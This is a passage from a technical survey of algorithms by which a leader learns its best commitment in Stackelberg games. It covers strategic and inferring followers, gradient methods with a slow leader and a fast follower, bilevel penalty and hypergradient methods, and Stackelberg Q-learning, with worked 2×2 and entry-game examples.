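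In the 2×2 game, suppose the leader uses bisection and the follower plays R only when the leader always plays D. The leader concludes that the switching point is p = 0 and commits to D. It then gets 2 instead of 2.5, and the follower gets 1 instead of 0.5. The follower loses less than 1 on each query it answers falsely, so it makes up the losses from ten queries within 20 rounds of the leader's commitment. A leader that knew the game could counter the bluff by repeating p = 0.49, since the follower would then lose 0.02 whenever it played L. Without that knowledge, the leader can't tell a bluffing follower from one that really prefers L.

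In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better learning algorithm could overcome this. In their model, the game is drawn from a known distribution. One player knows which game was drawn, and the other receives only an imperfect signal. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and the researchers looked for pairs of algorithms in which neither player gains by switching.

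The informed player can always get its Stackelberg value in some stable pair. In that pair, it repeats its Stackelberg strategy and the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which prevents the informed player from getting more than that value. For the uninformed player, the paper constructs two equally likely games in which no stable pair gives it its average Stackelberg value, however long they play. The uninformed player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can identify the game only from the other player's behaviour. But the informed player prefers the outcome that the uninformed player would aim for in the first game, so it behaves as if it were in the first game in both. Two such games exist for any signal that is less than perfectly accurate.

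In some stable pairs, the uninformed player eventually identifies the game but can't use what it knows, because the informed player would have hidden this information if it had expected the other player to use it. If the information instead comes from an outside source that grows more accurate over time, the uninformed player can reach its Stackelberg value.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader that knows the possible follower types and how likely each is. The leader commits in advance to a plan for how its strategy will depend on the follower's responses. The follower sees the plan and maximises its total payoff over all rounds. In the standard pricing problem, where a seller repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer, no such plan earns more than the best fixed price, so learning doesn't help. A buyer that expects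 a high price after accepting would refuse the first offer.

A small change to the problem makes learning worthwhile. Suppose the buyer values the item at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability, and the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best fixed strategy is a mixed one that charges 22 two thirds of the time and 61 otherwise. The expected price is 35, so two of the three types buy and the seller earns 23⅓ per round. Over two rounds, the seller can instead charge 61 first, then keep that price if the buyer accepts or switch to the mixed strategy if it refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 by accepting twice and only 61 by refusing first, so it accepts. The seller now averages 26⅙ per round. If the seller could charge 96, it would earn 32 per round at that fixed price, without learning.

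Albert and co-authors also give a general condition under which learning raises the leader's payoff. Some group of follower types must respond to the best fixed strategy with actions that no other type uses, and the leader must prefer a different strategy against that group. The leader then plays the fixed strategy until the last round and switches only if the follower has always responded like a member of the group. Other types would lower their own payoff in every round by imitating the group, so they don't imitate it if the game is long enough. Albert and co-authors prove that, if the leader has no dominant action, the probability that learning helps in a random game approaches one as the number of follower types grows. But the plan used in the proof improves the leader's payoff in only one round, so the result gives little indication of how large the gain is.

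Albert and co-authors measure the leader's success against that of a leader that never adapts, and they let the leader bind itself to a plan before the follower acts. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) uses a leader that knows the game as its benchmark, and both players choose their algorithms at the same time. Other methods assume a weaker follower. According to Albert and co-authors, a 2022 method by Haghtalab and co-authors works if the follower discounts the future more heavily than the leader does, because the follower then gains less from misleading the leader.

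### Followers that estimate the leader's strategy

Even an honest follower may have to infer the leader's probabilities from its past actions. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader that draws its actions from a fixed mixed strategy and a follower that best-responds to the frequencies it has seen so far. The paper calls the leader's resulting loss the inferability gap.

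One of its examples is a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. The car gets 0 if it stops, 2 if it proceeds while the pedestrian waits, and −8 if it proceeds while the pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian waits if the car stops more than half the time. If the pedestrian knows the probabilities, the car does best by stopping just over half the time, for an expected payoff of about 1. But if the pedestrian has seen the car only once, there is about an even chance that it proceeded, in which case the pedestrian will cross. The car's expected payoff in the second encounter is therefore about −1.5.

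In the 2×2 game, suppose the follower has seen 100 of the leader's actions and plays R if at most 50 of them were U, breaking ties in the leader's favour. If the leader plays U with probability p, its expected payoff is p + 2 · Pr(at most 50 of 100 are U).

| Probability of U | Chance that the follower plays R | Leader's payoff | Payoff if the follower knew p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
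| 0.40 | 98% | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| 0.45 | 87% | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| 0.49 | 62% | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| 0.50 | 54% | 1.58 | 2.50 |

The commitment that is optimal against a fully informed follower earns less here than always playing D. The best commitment is about 0.39, and anything from 0.38 to 0.40 earns about 2.37. After 10,000 observations, the leader can raise it to about 0.484 and earn 2.48.

Karabag and co-authors bound the gap for any such game. With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the gap after k observed actions is at most

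ν / (d · √k), where ν = √(Σₐ x(a)(1 − x(a))).

Here ν measures how random the leader's strategy is, and d is its distance from the nearest switching point, where the follower's best response changes. The gap is therefore small if the leader is nearly deterministic or stays well away from the switching point. The bound can be very loose. For p = 0.4 and 100 observations, it allows a loss of about 1.5, while the actual loss is 0.03. A second bound in the paper falls exponentially with k. But a leader that must stay within ε of the Stackelberg value has to stay close to the switching point, and in one 2×2 game its gap remains at least ε until the follower has seen on the order of 1/ε² actions, which is about 250 for ε = 0.01.

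The paper extends the analysis to logit responses, in which the follower plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled payoff. This follower changes its behaviour gradually, so the bound no longer depends on d. A similar result holds in stochastic games if the follower is also myopic, considering only its current reward. In a simulated driving experiment with human participants, less random strategies also gave the car higher rewards.

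A leader could avoid sampling error by alternating between D and U. A follower that looks only at frequencies would then always play R, and the leader would average 2.5. But a follower that noticed the pattern could predict each action, and the leader would average only 1.5.

### What the leader can secure against each follower

In the table, V is the Stackelberg value and T is the number of rounds.

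| Follower | What the leader knows | What the leader can secure | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | The game | About V | In the 2×2 game, the average loss falls as T^(−1/4) if the follower's regret is √T |
| No-swap-regret | The game | About V, and no more | Depends on how fast swap regret falls |
| Mean-based and no-regret | The game | About V, and more in some games | Planning a near-optimal sequence is NP-hard |
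| Low adaptive regret | Its own payoffs | V − ε, if no response region is tiny | Polynomial in Q/ε, for a method with Q queries |
| Mean-based | Its own payoffs | V − ε | Exponential in the number of leader actions in some games |
| Mean-based | Its own payoffs | A local optimum, which may be far below V | Polynomial in the size of the game, exponential in 1/(εδ) |
| Learning from noisy rewards | Its own noisy rewards | A benchmark that allows for small mistakes | Regret of about T^(2/3) |
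| Strategic and fully informed | The distribution of games and an imperfect signal | Less than V on average in some games | More rounds don't close the gap |
| Strategic, sees the leader's plan in advance | The possible types and their probabilities | At least the best fixed strategy's payoff, and often more | Two rounds are enough in the pricing example |
| Estimates the leader's strategy from k actions | The game | V minus a safety margin and the inferability gap | For a fixed strategy, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k |

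## Gradient methods with a slow leader and a fast follower

The query methods in the earlier sections locate the boundaries between response regions, and the number of queries they need can grow exponentially with the number of actions. A leader whose strategy covers many states, or comes from a neural network, usually learns by gradient ascent instead. It estimates which small change in its strategy would raise its payoff fastest, makes that change and repeats. The leader moves towards a Stackelberg strategy only if the estimate includes the follower's reaction to the change.

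### The total derivative

Write x for the leader's strategy, y for the follower's, and r(x) for the follower's best response to x. If r changes smoothly with x, the leader's payoff u_L(x, r(x)) changes at the rate

∂u_L/∂x + ∂u_L/∂y · dr/dx.

The first term of this total derivative is the direct effect of the leader's change while the follower's strategy stays fixed, and the second is the effect through the follower's response. Simultaneous learners use only the first term.

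The leader rarely has a formula for r, but the implicit function theorem gives its slope. At a best response, a small change in y no longer raises the follower's payoff, so ∂u_F/∂y = 0. When x changes, y has to change by just enough to keep this derivative at zero:

∂²u_F/∂y∂x + ∂²u_F/∂y² · dr/dx = 0, so dr/dx = −(∂²u_F/∂y²)⁻¹ · ∂²u_F/∂y∂x.

Von Stackelberg's duopoly from the first section is a simple case. The follower earns y(4,000 − x − y), so its second derivative in y is −2 and the mixed one is −1. This gives a response slope of −1/2, so the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the leader adds. The leader earns x(4,000 − x − y), so the direct effect is 4,000 − 2x − y and the effect through the follower is x/2. At the Nash outcome of 1,333 units each, the direct effect is zero, and a simultaneous learner stops there. The total derivative at that point is still 667, so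 a Stackelberg learner keeps raising its output until it reaches 2,000, where the direct effect and the effect through the follower cancel.

The leader needs two sets of second derivatives of the follower's payoff. One is the Hessian, taken with respect to the follower's parameters, and the other is the mixed derivatives. The leader needs only first derivatives of its own payoff. If the follower has 10,000 parameters, the Hessian has 100 million entries, and the leader has to solve a linear system with it at every update. In reinforcement learning, the leader also has to estimate these derivatives from sampled play. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, warn that such estimates can require a lot of computation and have high variance.

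### Why finite actions need a smoothed response

In the 2×2 game, the follower's exact best response jumps from R to L when p, the probability of U, passes one half. The slope of this response is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. A leader that used this slope would follow only the direct effect, which is 1, and would move to p = 1 and the Nash payoff. The formula above also fails, because the follower's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the Hessian is zero and has no inverse.

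The logit response from the previous section solves this problem. Let k be the factor that scales the follower's payoffs, so that a larger k means a sharper response. R pays the follower 1 − 2p more than L, so it plays R with probability

s = 1/(1 + exp(−k(1 − 2p))).

When k is near zero the follower almost tosses a coin, and as k grows it approaches an exact best response. The same s is also the exact best response of a follower that receives a bonus of 1/k times the entropy of its strategy, a measure of how evenly it mixes. The bonus makes the follower's objective curved instead of linear. Its second derivative in s is now −1/(k · s(1 − s)) and the mixed derivative is −2, so the implicit function theorem gives ds/dp = −2k · s(1 − s). The leader earns p + 2s, and its total derivative is

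1 − 4k · s(1 − s).

For k = 10, this is zero at p ≈ 0.318 and p ≈ 0.682, negative between them and positive outside. A leader that starts below 0.682 ends at 0.318 and earns about 2.27, while one that starts above 0.682 ends at p = 1 and earns about 1. A leader that ignores the follower's response ends at p = 1 from every starting point.

| Sharpness k | Leader's good optimum | Payoff there | Starts that end at p = 1 |
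|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.211 | 2.11 | above 0.789 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 2.27 | above 0.682 |
| 100 | 0.470 | 2.47 | above 0.530 |
| 1,000 | 0.496 | 2.495 | above 0.504 |

With a sharper follower, the leader can earn nearly the full Stackelberg value of 2.5, but learning becomes harder. At k = 100, the optimum is only 0.06 away from the point where the leader starts drifting towards p = 1. The payoff also curves so sharply at the optimum that gradient ascent can't converge with a learning rate above about 0.01. At k = 10, the learning rate can be ten times as large.

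An experimenter who simulates the follower can choose k, and may get a better result by starting it low and raising it gradually. A leader that starts at p = 0.9 goes to p = 1 if k is 10. If k is 2, it moves down to about 0.06, and as k rises it can then follow the good optimum up to 0.318 and 0.470. But k has to start above 1, because at 1 or below the total derivative is never negative and the leader always ends at p = 1.

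If the follower is a real agent, k is a property of that agent, and the leader can misjudge it. A leader that commits to 0.49 because it expects an exact best response earns only 1.59 against a follower with k = 10. The opposite mistake reduces the leader's payoff much less, since committing to 0.318 earns 2.318 against an exact best response.

### Two step sizes

The formula for the response slope holds only when the follower is at its best response. The leader could wait for the follower to settle after every update, but that is slow. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, let both players update in every round, with steps of different sizes:

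x ← x + αₜ · (estimated total derivative of u_L)

y ← y + βₜ · (estimated ∂u_F/∂y)

The ratio αₜ/βₜ of the leader's step size to the follower's goes to zero. The leader eventually changes so slowly that the follower can adapt as if the leader were fixed, and the leader can treat the follower as having already adapted to its current strategy.

In the 2×2 game with k = 10, the follower responds to p = 0.155 by playing R with probability 0.999. If the leader moved to p = 0.7 before the follower adjusted, the leader would calculate a slope of 0.96 and keep increasing p. By the time the follower adjusted, p would be above 0.682, where even the correct derivative would move the leader towards p = 1.

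Fiez and colleagues tested the method on a duopoly between firms with different unit costs, adding random noise to every update. The leader's step size was 1/t and the follower's was 1/t^(2/3), so the follower's steps were ten times as large after 1,000 rounds and a hundred times as large after a million. Outputs settled at the Stackelberg equilibrium of 46 units for the leader and 26 for the follower. Simultaneous gradient learners settled at the Nash equilibrium of 30.67 and 33.67. By the paper's formulas, leading raises the leader's profit from about 940 to 1,058 and lowers the follower's from about 1,133 to 676.

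The method looks for what Fiez and colleagues call a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point the follower's derivative ∂u_F/∂y is zero, the leader's total derivative is zero, and the leader's payoff curves downwards in every direction once the follower's response is counted. These conditions describe a local optimum. In the 2×2 game with k = 10, they hold at p = 0.318 but not at the end point p = 1, where the leader's total derivative is still about 1 and the leader stops only because a probability can't exceed 1.

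Their convergence theorem assumes the following:

- The derivatives in both updates change smoothly, and the total derivative is bounded.
- The noise in the gradient estimates averages out to zero.
- Each player's step sizes add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, but their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out.
- For each fixed leader strategy, the follower's gradient ascent leads to a single response, and this response changes gradually with x.
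- The leader's own ascent, with the follower always at its best response, leads to a stable point.

If learning starts near the equilibrium, the last two conditions need to hold only near it, and the two strategies converge to it. A second theorem gives a finite-time guarantee that once the players are close to a stable equilibrium, they stay within a small distance of it with high probability.

These results don't guarantee that the leader starts in the right region or that it finds the best equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, each player picks a position on a circle and wants to be near a favourite spot and far from the other player. The game has two Stackelberg equilibria, and the starting positions determine which one the players reach. The leader's payoff happens to be the same in both, but in the 2×2 game it differs by more than 1.2 between a good and a bad start.

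Fiez and colleagues also warn that in general-sum games the joint updates can cycle or settle at a stable point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that in zero-sum games every stable point of the Stackelberg updates is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. A flat training curve is therefore stronger evidence of a Stackelberg equilibrium in a zero-sum game than in a game where the players' interests partly coincide.

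### From one state to many

With several states, the follower's response depends on the rewards it expects later, so the derivatives of that response involve long-run values. *Learning in Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, by Das, Nortmann and colleagues, extends the two-step-size method to stochastic games with finitely many states and actions. Both players use stationary strategies with one parameter for each action in each state, and play each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. An entropy bonus at every step gives the follower a unique response, as in the 2×2 game. When the leader's strategy is fixed, the follower's value approaches its optimum exponentially fast.

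Das and colleagues prove that the leader reaches a stationary point, where its total derivative is zero. They assume that the follower's Hessian is invertible. For this to hold, the experimenter first has to remove a redundancy, since adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the strategy unchanged. They also assume that the parameters stay bounded. That assumption fails in the 2×2 game when the leader starts above 0.682, because p then approaches 1, which requires the gap between the parameters for U and D to grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the runs that end in the Nash outcome.

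*Stackelberg Policy Gradient*, an earlier paper from 2022, compares Stackelberg and simultaneous learners in zero-sum and non-zero-sum Markov games. The leader did better in training, but when the trained agents met in a tournament, leaders and followers performed about as well as simultaneous learners. This may be because a leader's strategy helps only against an opponent that adapts to it.

The total derivative can also improve learning inside a single agent. An actor-critic program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward they will bring. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as players in a Stackelberg game in which the leader follows its total derivative. The paper derives the corresponding policy gradient and proves local convergence to a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader can compute the follower's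 second derivatives because the same program contains both players, whereas a leader that faces a separate agent usually can't.

### Learning without the follower's payoffs

A leader that can't differentiate the follower's payoff can still change its strategy slightly, wait for the follower to adapt, and see what happens to its own payoff. The change in payoff already includes both terms of the total derivative. Loftin and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, Hi-C, in which each update has three steps:

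1. Move every coordinate of x up or down by a small amount δ, choosing each direction with a coin toss.
2. Play the changed strategy for long enough that the follower's response nearly settles, and record the leader's payoff.
3. Change each coordinate of x by the step size times the payoff divided by δ, with a plus sign if the coordinate went up and a minus sign if it went down.

A single estimate of this kind is very noisy. In the 2×2 game with k = 10, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the payoff is 2.266 after a move up and 2.260 after a move down. The two possible slope estimates are therefore about +226.6 and −226.0. They average 0.29, which is close to the true slope, but the leader needs many small updates before the errors cancel. Loftin and colleagues suggest subtracting a baseline payoff to reduce the noise.

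In *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2023) test both the current strategy and the changed one and use the difference in payoff. In the same example, the two possible estimates are 0.22 and 0.36, and their average is unchanged. Each update requires a second waiting period.

How long the leader must wait depends on how quickly the follower learns. In Hi-C, δ shrinks over time, and the follower's distance from its best response must shrink faster, or the leader will mistake unfinished adaptation for the effect of its own change. If the follower uses gradient ascent on a strongly concave payoff, the waiting time needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of updates. If the payoff is nearly flat, the follower can move so slowly that it seems to have settled when it hasn't. The leader therefore needs to know roughly how fast the follower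 learns, but not its payoffs or learning rule.

Loftin and colleagues prove that the leader converges to the set of points where its total derivative is zero, provided the waits are long enough. They tested Hi-C in a duopoly over 32 runs, and it reached the Stackelberg outputs of 24.5 and 12.25 units. The leader's profit at those outputs is about 300, compared with 267 in the Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not cover these runs because they let δ shrink as n^(−0.6) over n updates. No choice of step sizes can then meet the theorem's conditions, which require the steps to add up to infinity while the noise they introduce stays finite.

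For the two-query method, Maheshwari and colleagues prove that with d leader parameters, the smallest expected squared gradient over T updates is at most on the order of d/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, this bound falls to 0.01 after 10,000 updates for one parameter and 100 million for a hundred. If the follower approaches its best response exponentially fast, each waiting period again needs to grow only logarithmically with T. The method also avoids saddle points in the long run, provided the leader's objective curves away from each of them in some direction. In a simulation, the leader set road tolls on a model of the Sioux Falls network without knowing how many people travelled between which places. It saw only the congestion that followed each set of tolls.

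Both proofs require a response that changes smoothly with x, so neither covers a follower that plays an exact best response over finite actions. But methods based on trial changes can still detect a jump that a derivative misses. At p = 0.495 with δ = 0.01, a leader facing an exact best response gets 0.505 after raising p by δ and 2.485 after lowering it by δ, an average slope of −99. The leader therefore lowers p before it reaches one half. At p = 0.4 with the same δ, the follower plays R against both trial strategies, and the leader keeps raising p.

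Loftin and colleagues also let two such learners negotiate who leads. Each tries both leading and following, then shifts probability towards the role that earned more reward. They leave open in which games this leads to fixed roles. *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (2023) gives a further reason to assume little about the follower: a human follower's cost function may be unknown, and people may not learn in the way any existing algorithm does.

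### Estimating a logit follower's payoffs

The frequency of a logit follower's mistakes shows the leader how far its strategy is from the boundary, whereas an exact best response shows only which side the strategy is on. In the 2×2 game, the log-odds of R against L are k(1 − 2p), which is linear in p. Suppose the leader observes R in 98.2% of rounds at p = 0.3 and in 50% at p = 0.5. The log-odds are then 4 and 0, so the line is 10 − 20p. The leader can now predict the response to any p and calculate that p = 0.318 is the best commitment, without taking any gradient steps. It doesn't have to separate k from the size of the follower's payoffs, because only their product affects behaviour.

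Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, develop this idea for Markov games with a fixed number of steps, H. The leader announces its strategy and then sees the states, both players' actions and its own rewards, but not the follower's rewards. In state s, the follower plays action b with probability

exp(k · [Q(s, b) − V(s)]),

where Q(s, b) is its value from playing b and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting solution is a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium: the leader's best strategy against such a follower, together with the follower's response. In the paper's main model, the leader's action may also depend on the follower's action in the same step, but the authors note that the model is easy to change to one in which it depends only on the state.

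The leader estimates the follower's rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed actions most probable. It can't distinguish two reward functions that differ by a constant in each state, but this doesn't matter for a myopic follower, which makes the same choices under both. A myopic follower's Q is its current reward. If the follower is farsighted, Q includes later rewards too, so the leader must also learn the game's transition probabilities.

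An early estimate can be far off, because the leader earns less when it plays strategies that reveal more about the follower. At p = 0.1 in the 2×2 game with k = 10, the follower plays L only about three times in 10,000 rounds. At p = 0.5, it plays L half the time, but the leader earns only 1.5. Chen and colleagues therefore keep every reward function that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. A leader that can keep playing chooses the strategy with the highest payoff under the most favourable of these functions, so it tries out strategies it is unsure about. A leader that has only a fixed set of past games chooses the strategy with the highest payoff under the least favourable function.

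The paper proves that the online leader's total regret grows more slowly than the number of games. Its bound on how far the leader can misjudge a strategy's value has one part for errors in the leader's own value estimates and another for errors in the predicted response. The second part sums the errors in the follower's predicted action probabilities over all steps and multiplies the total by H, so small errors matter more in long games. The proofs cover very general models, but the paper gives computationally efficient versions only for myopic followers and for rewards and transitions that are linear in known features.

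### Replacing the second derivatives

Recent methods for two-level problems try to keep the total derivative but avoid the Hessian. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes penalty methods as a way to avoid calculating the leader's gradient through the response explicitly. The leader's problem becomes

maximise u_L(x, y) − λ · [u_F(x, r(x)) − u_F(x, y)] over x and y.

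The bracket is the amount the follower loses by playing y instead of its best response, and λ sets how heavily the leader is penalised for that loss. As λ grows, y has to approach r(x). *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) proves that the gradient of the penalised problem differs from the true total derivative by an amount proportional to 1/λ, and uses the method with several followers.

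The 2×2 game shows how first derivatives can replace second ones here. For a given p, the leader solves the follower's problem twice: once with the follower's own payoffs, which gives s, and once with an extra payoff of 2/λ for playing R, which gives a slightly higher probability s′. The slope of the penalised problem is

1 − 2λ(s′ − s).

The difference between the two responses measures how sensitive the follower is to a change in incentives, which the Hessian would otherwise provide. At p = 0.3 and k = 10, the true slope is 0.293. The penalised slope is 0.358 for λ = 100 and 0.300 for λ = 1,000. But the larger λ also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.0001 in either response changes the slope by 0.2.

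Because of this trade-off, penalty methods need many gradient evaluations or samples. For a fixed number of followers, Niu and colleagues prove a bound of slightly more than 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to bring the leader's gradient below ε. They assume that the followers' payoffs are strongly curved, which the raw payoffs of a finite game are not. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) gives a similar method for followers who play a zero-sum game against each other. That method needs about 1/ε³ samples to reach an approximate stationary point.

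Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, reduce this to about 1/ε² samples for a leader that sets the reward function of a single learning agent. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants. They differentiate the formula for the logit response directly. The logarithm of an action's probability is k times Q − V, so its derivative is k times the difference between the derivatives of Q and V. Each of those two derivatives is a discounted sum of future reward derivatives, so the leader can estimate it with ordinary reinforcement learning by treating the reward's derivative as the reward. In the 2×2 game, this gives the same response slope as before, −2k · s(1 − s), without computing a Hessian.

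If the follower's network can't represent the logit response exactly, the estimated gradient has an error that more samples don't remove. Saxena and colleagues also assume that the leader affects only the follower's rewards. In a stochastic game, the leader's strategy usually changes the transition probabilities too, so the derivatives of Q and V need another term for the resulting change in the follower's value.

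## Learning action values in stochastic games

Q-learning estimates what each action is worth one state at a time, whereas the gradient methods in the previous section adjust the leader's whole strategy at once. The Stackelberg version treats every state as a small leader-follower game whose payoffs include the value of what comes later.

### A small game in every state

The learner keeps two tables. Q_L(s, a, b) estimates the leader's discounted return if the players choose a and b in state s and follow their current strategies afterwards, and Q_F(s, a, b) does the same for the follower. In any one state, the two tables form a payoff matrix like that of the 2×2 game. Each learning step goes as follows:

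1. The players act in state s, usually according to their current strategies but sometimes at random, so that every pair of actions gets tried.
2. The learner records the actions a and b, the rewards r_L and r_F, and the next state s′.
3. It solves the one-step Stackelberg game in s′, using the two tables as payoffs. Call the players' payoffs in that solution W_L(s′) and W_F(s′).
4. It moves both entries for (s, a, b) towards the new estimates, with a learning rate α between 0 and 1:

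Q_L(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q_L(s, a, b) + α · [r_L + γ · W_L(s′)]

Q_F(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q_F(s, a, b) + α · [r_F + γ · W_F(s′)]

In Könönen's 2004 version, the leader chooses a single action and the follower sees it. In step 3, the learner then only has to look up the follower's best reply to each leader action in Q_F and choose the leader action with the highest Q_L given that reply. To learn a mixed commitment, the learner instead solves the linear programs from the section on exact answers.

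In the repeated 2×2 game, the value of future rounds adds the same amount to every cell, so the solution is the same as for a single round. The leader gets 2.5 per round with mixed commitments and 2 with Könönen's rule.

The leader needs the follower's table to solve the one-step games. *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that Könönen's leader has access to the follower's rewards for this reason. If the leader announces its action in every state, the follower doesn't need a model of the leader. If both players keep both tables and the leader's best action is always unique, they can work out the same solution without communicating.

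A small error in the follower's table can push a leader with a mixed strategy past the follower's switching point. If the entry for (D, R) is 0.02 too high in the 2×2 game, the leader commits to a probability of 0.505 and gets 0.505 per round instead of the 2.505 it expects.

### Why the usual convergence proof fails

Value iteration applies the same updates to a game with known rules. It averages over the possible rewards and next states instead of sampling them, and it updates every entry in each sweep. It always converges for a single agent. If two tables differ by at most δ in every entry, their highest entries in any state also differ by at most δ, and discounting reduces this to at most γδ after one sweep. An update that shrinks all distances by such a factor is a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same fixed point from any starting table.

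A Stackelberg update doesn't have this property because the follower's choice determines which entry of the leader's table the update uses. A tiny change in the follower's values can change that choice and make the leader's value jump to that of a different entry.

The entry-state game of Bucarey and colleagues, described earlier, shows what can happen. In the entry state, the leader either punishes or accommodates, and the follower either stays or leaves. The payoffs are for the leader and then the follower:

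| | Follower stays | Follower leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leader punishes | −1, −2, then the final state | −2, −2, then the final state |
| Leader accommodates | 0, 1, then the entry state again | 1, 1, then the final state |

Both discount factors are 1/2. In the final state, the leader earns 2 at every step and the follower earns nothing, so the state's value is 4 to the leader and 0 to the follower. The current estimates of the entry state's value to the leader and the follower are w and z, respectively.

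If the leader accommodates, the follower expects 1 + z/2 from staying and 1 from leaving. If the leader punishes, the follower gets −2 either way. So unless the leader always punishes, the follower stays if z is positive and leaves if z is negative. When the follower leaves, the leader gets 1 + 4/2 = 3 by accommodating. When the follower stays, the leader gets w/2 by accommodating and −1 + 4/2 = 1 by punishing. At w = 2, raising z from −0.01 to 0.01 cuts the leader's value from 3 to 1.

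Starting from zero for the entry state, value iteration produces the following estimates:

| Sweep | Old estimates (w, z) | Leader | Follower | New estimates (w, z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Accommodates | Leaves, by the tie rule | 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | Accommodates | Stays | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | Punishes | Stays | 1, −2 |
| 4 | 1, −2 | Accommodates | Leaves | 3, 1 |

The fourth sweep gives the same estimates as the first, so the cycle never ends.

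### What a fixed point means

Bucarey and colleagues call a pair of stationary strategies a fixed-point equilibrium if solving the one-step game in each state, using both players' long-run values under that pair, gives the same pair. If value iteration converges, it converges to such a pair.

The best stationary commitment need not be a fixed point of value iteration. In the entry state, the leader's best stationary strategy is to punish a third of the time, which gives the players values of 2 and 0. One more sweep changes these values to 3 and 1, because the leader accommodates in the current step and relies on punishment in the next step to make the follower leave. A stationary leader can't do this, because both steps take place in the same state and it must use the same strategy in both.

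Value iteration thus solves the problem of a leader that makes a new commitment at every step and takes its own later behaviour as given. Chen and colleagues call the solution a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium and note that dynamic programming can find it. A leader that commits once for the whole game seeks a global Stackelberg equilibrium, which dynamic programming can't find in general. If the game has a fixed last step, the backward calculation always ends. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Stackelberg Security Games* (Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath, 2020) combines this calculation with learned action values for games in which only the follower sees the state.

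The entry-state game also shows how much the leader can lose by making a new commitment at every step. The follower's discount factor is 1/2 throughout this table:

| Leader's discount factor | Leader's best stationary payoff from the entry state | Result of value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | Cycles through 3, 1.5 and 1 |

At 1/8, the leader does best by promising to be generous in the final state. Value iteration never finds this promise, because a leader already in the final state gains nothing by keeping it. At 1/4, the leader should punish a third of the time, but value iteration settles on a leader that always accommodates and a follower that never leaves. Above 1/3, the game has no fixed-point equilibrium.

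At a fixed point, the follower's strategy is still a best response to the leader's, so the leader can obtain its payoff there. That payoff is a lower bound on the payoff of the best stationary strategy from the same state.

Value iteration may fail to find a fixed-point equilibrium even when one exists and is also a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Another two-state game in the paper, with both discount factors at 1/2, has such an equilibrium, with values to the leader of 0.27 and 0.54 in the two states. Starting from zero, value iteration does not reach it, and neither does policy iteration, which computes the exact long-run values of the current strategies before each improvement. The nonlinear program of Vorobeychik and Singh did find it. In a third game, with discount factors of 0.9, all three methods agree, although no theorem in the paper guarantees this.

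Bucarey and colleagues also tested value iteration on a patrol game in which a defender and an attacker move between ten locations. With a follower discount factor of 0.9, value iteration converged on every map. On a ring of locations, the defender's average value was −17.7, compared with 6.8 for a heuristic that solved each state as a one-shot game. This comparison favors the heuristic, because the researchers evaluated it against the attacker's one-shot responses instead of the best response of an attacker who values future rewards. The results therefore don't show which strategy would do better against such an attacker.

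### Followers whose choices don't depend on the future

The contraction property holds again in games with a myopic follower strategy, where the follower either ignores future rewards or can't affect the next state. In the second case, even a patient follower can act myopically because its current choice doesn't affect what happens later.

Bucarey and colleagues' proof works because the follower's set of best responses to each leader strategy is now fixed. Changing the leader's value estimates can alter how the follower breaks a tie within that set, but can't add or remove a response. Since the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader's value is the highest payoff over a set of options that doesn't change between sweeps. The single-agent argument then applies, and each sweep multiplies the largest difference by at most the leader's discount factor γ.

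The error after n sweeps is at most 2γⁿ · r/(1 − γ), where r is the leader's largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.9 and r = 3, this falls below 0.01 after 83 sweeps. In practice, the sweeps stop when no value changes by more than some ε. The resulting strategy's value is within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the best, or 18ε for γ = 0.9. Policy iteration also converges in these games, and it was faster than value iteration in all the patrol tests. On the ring with a myopic attacker, the defender's average value was 10.0, against 8.4 for the one-shot heuristic.

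Similar proofs work for zero-sum games and team games with equal discount factors. In these games, the leader's values determine the follower's, so the follower's values can't change independently and cause a jump.

### An error bound for general games

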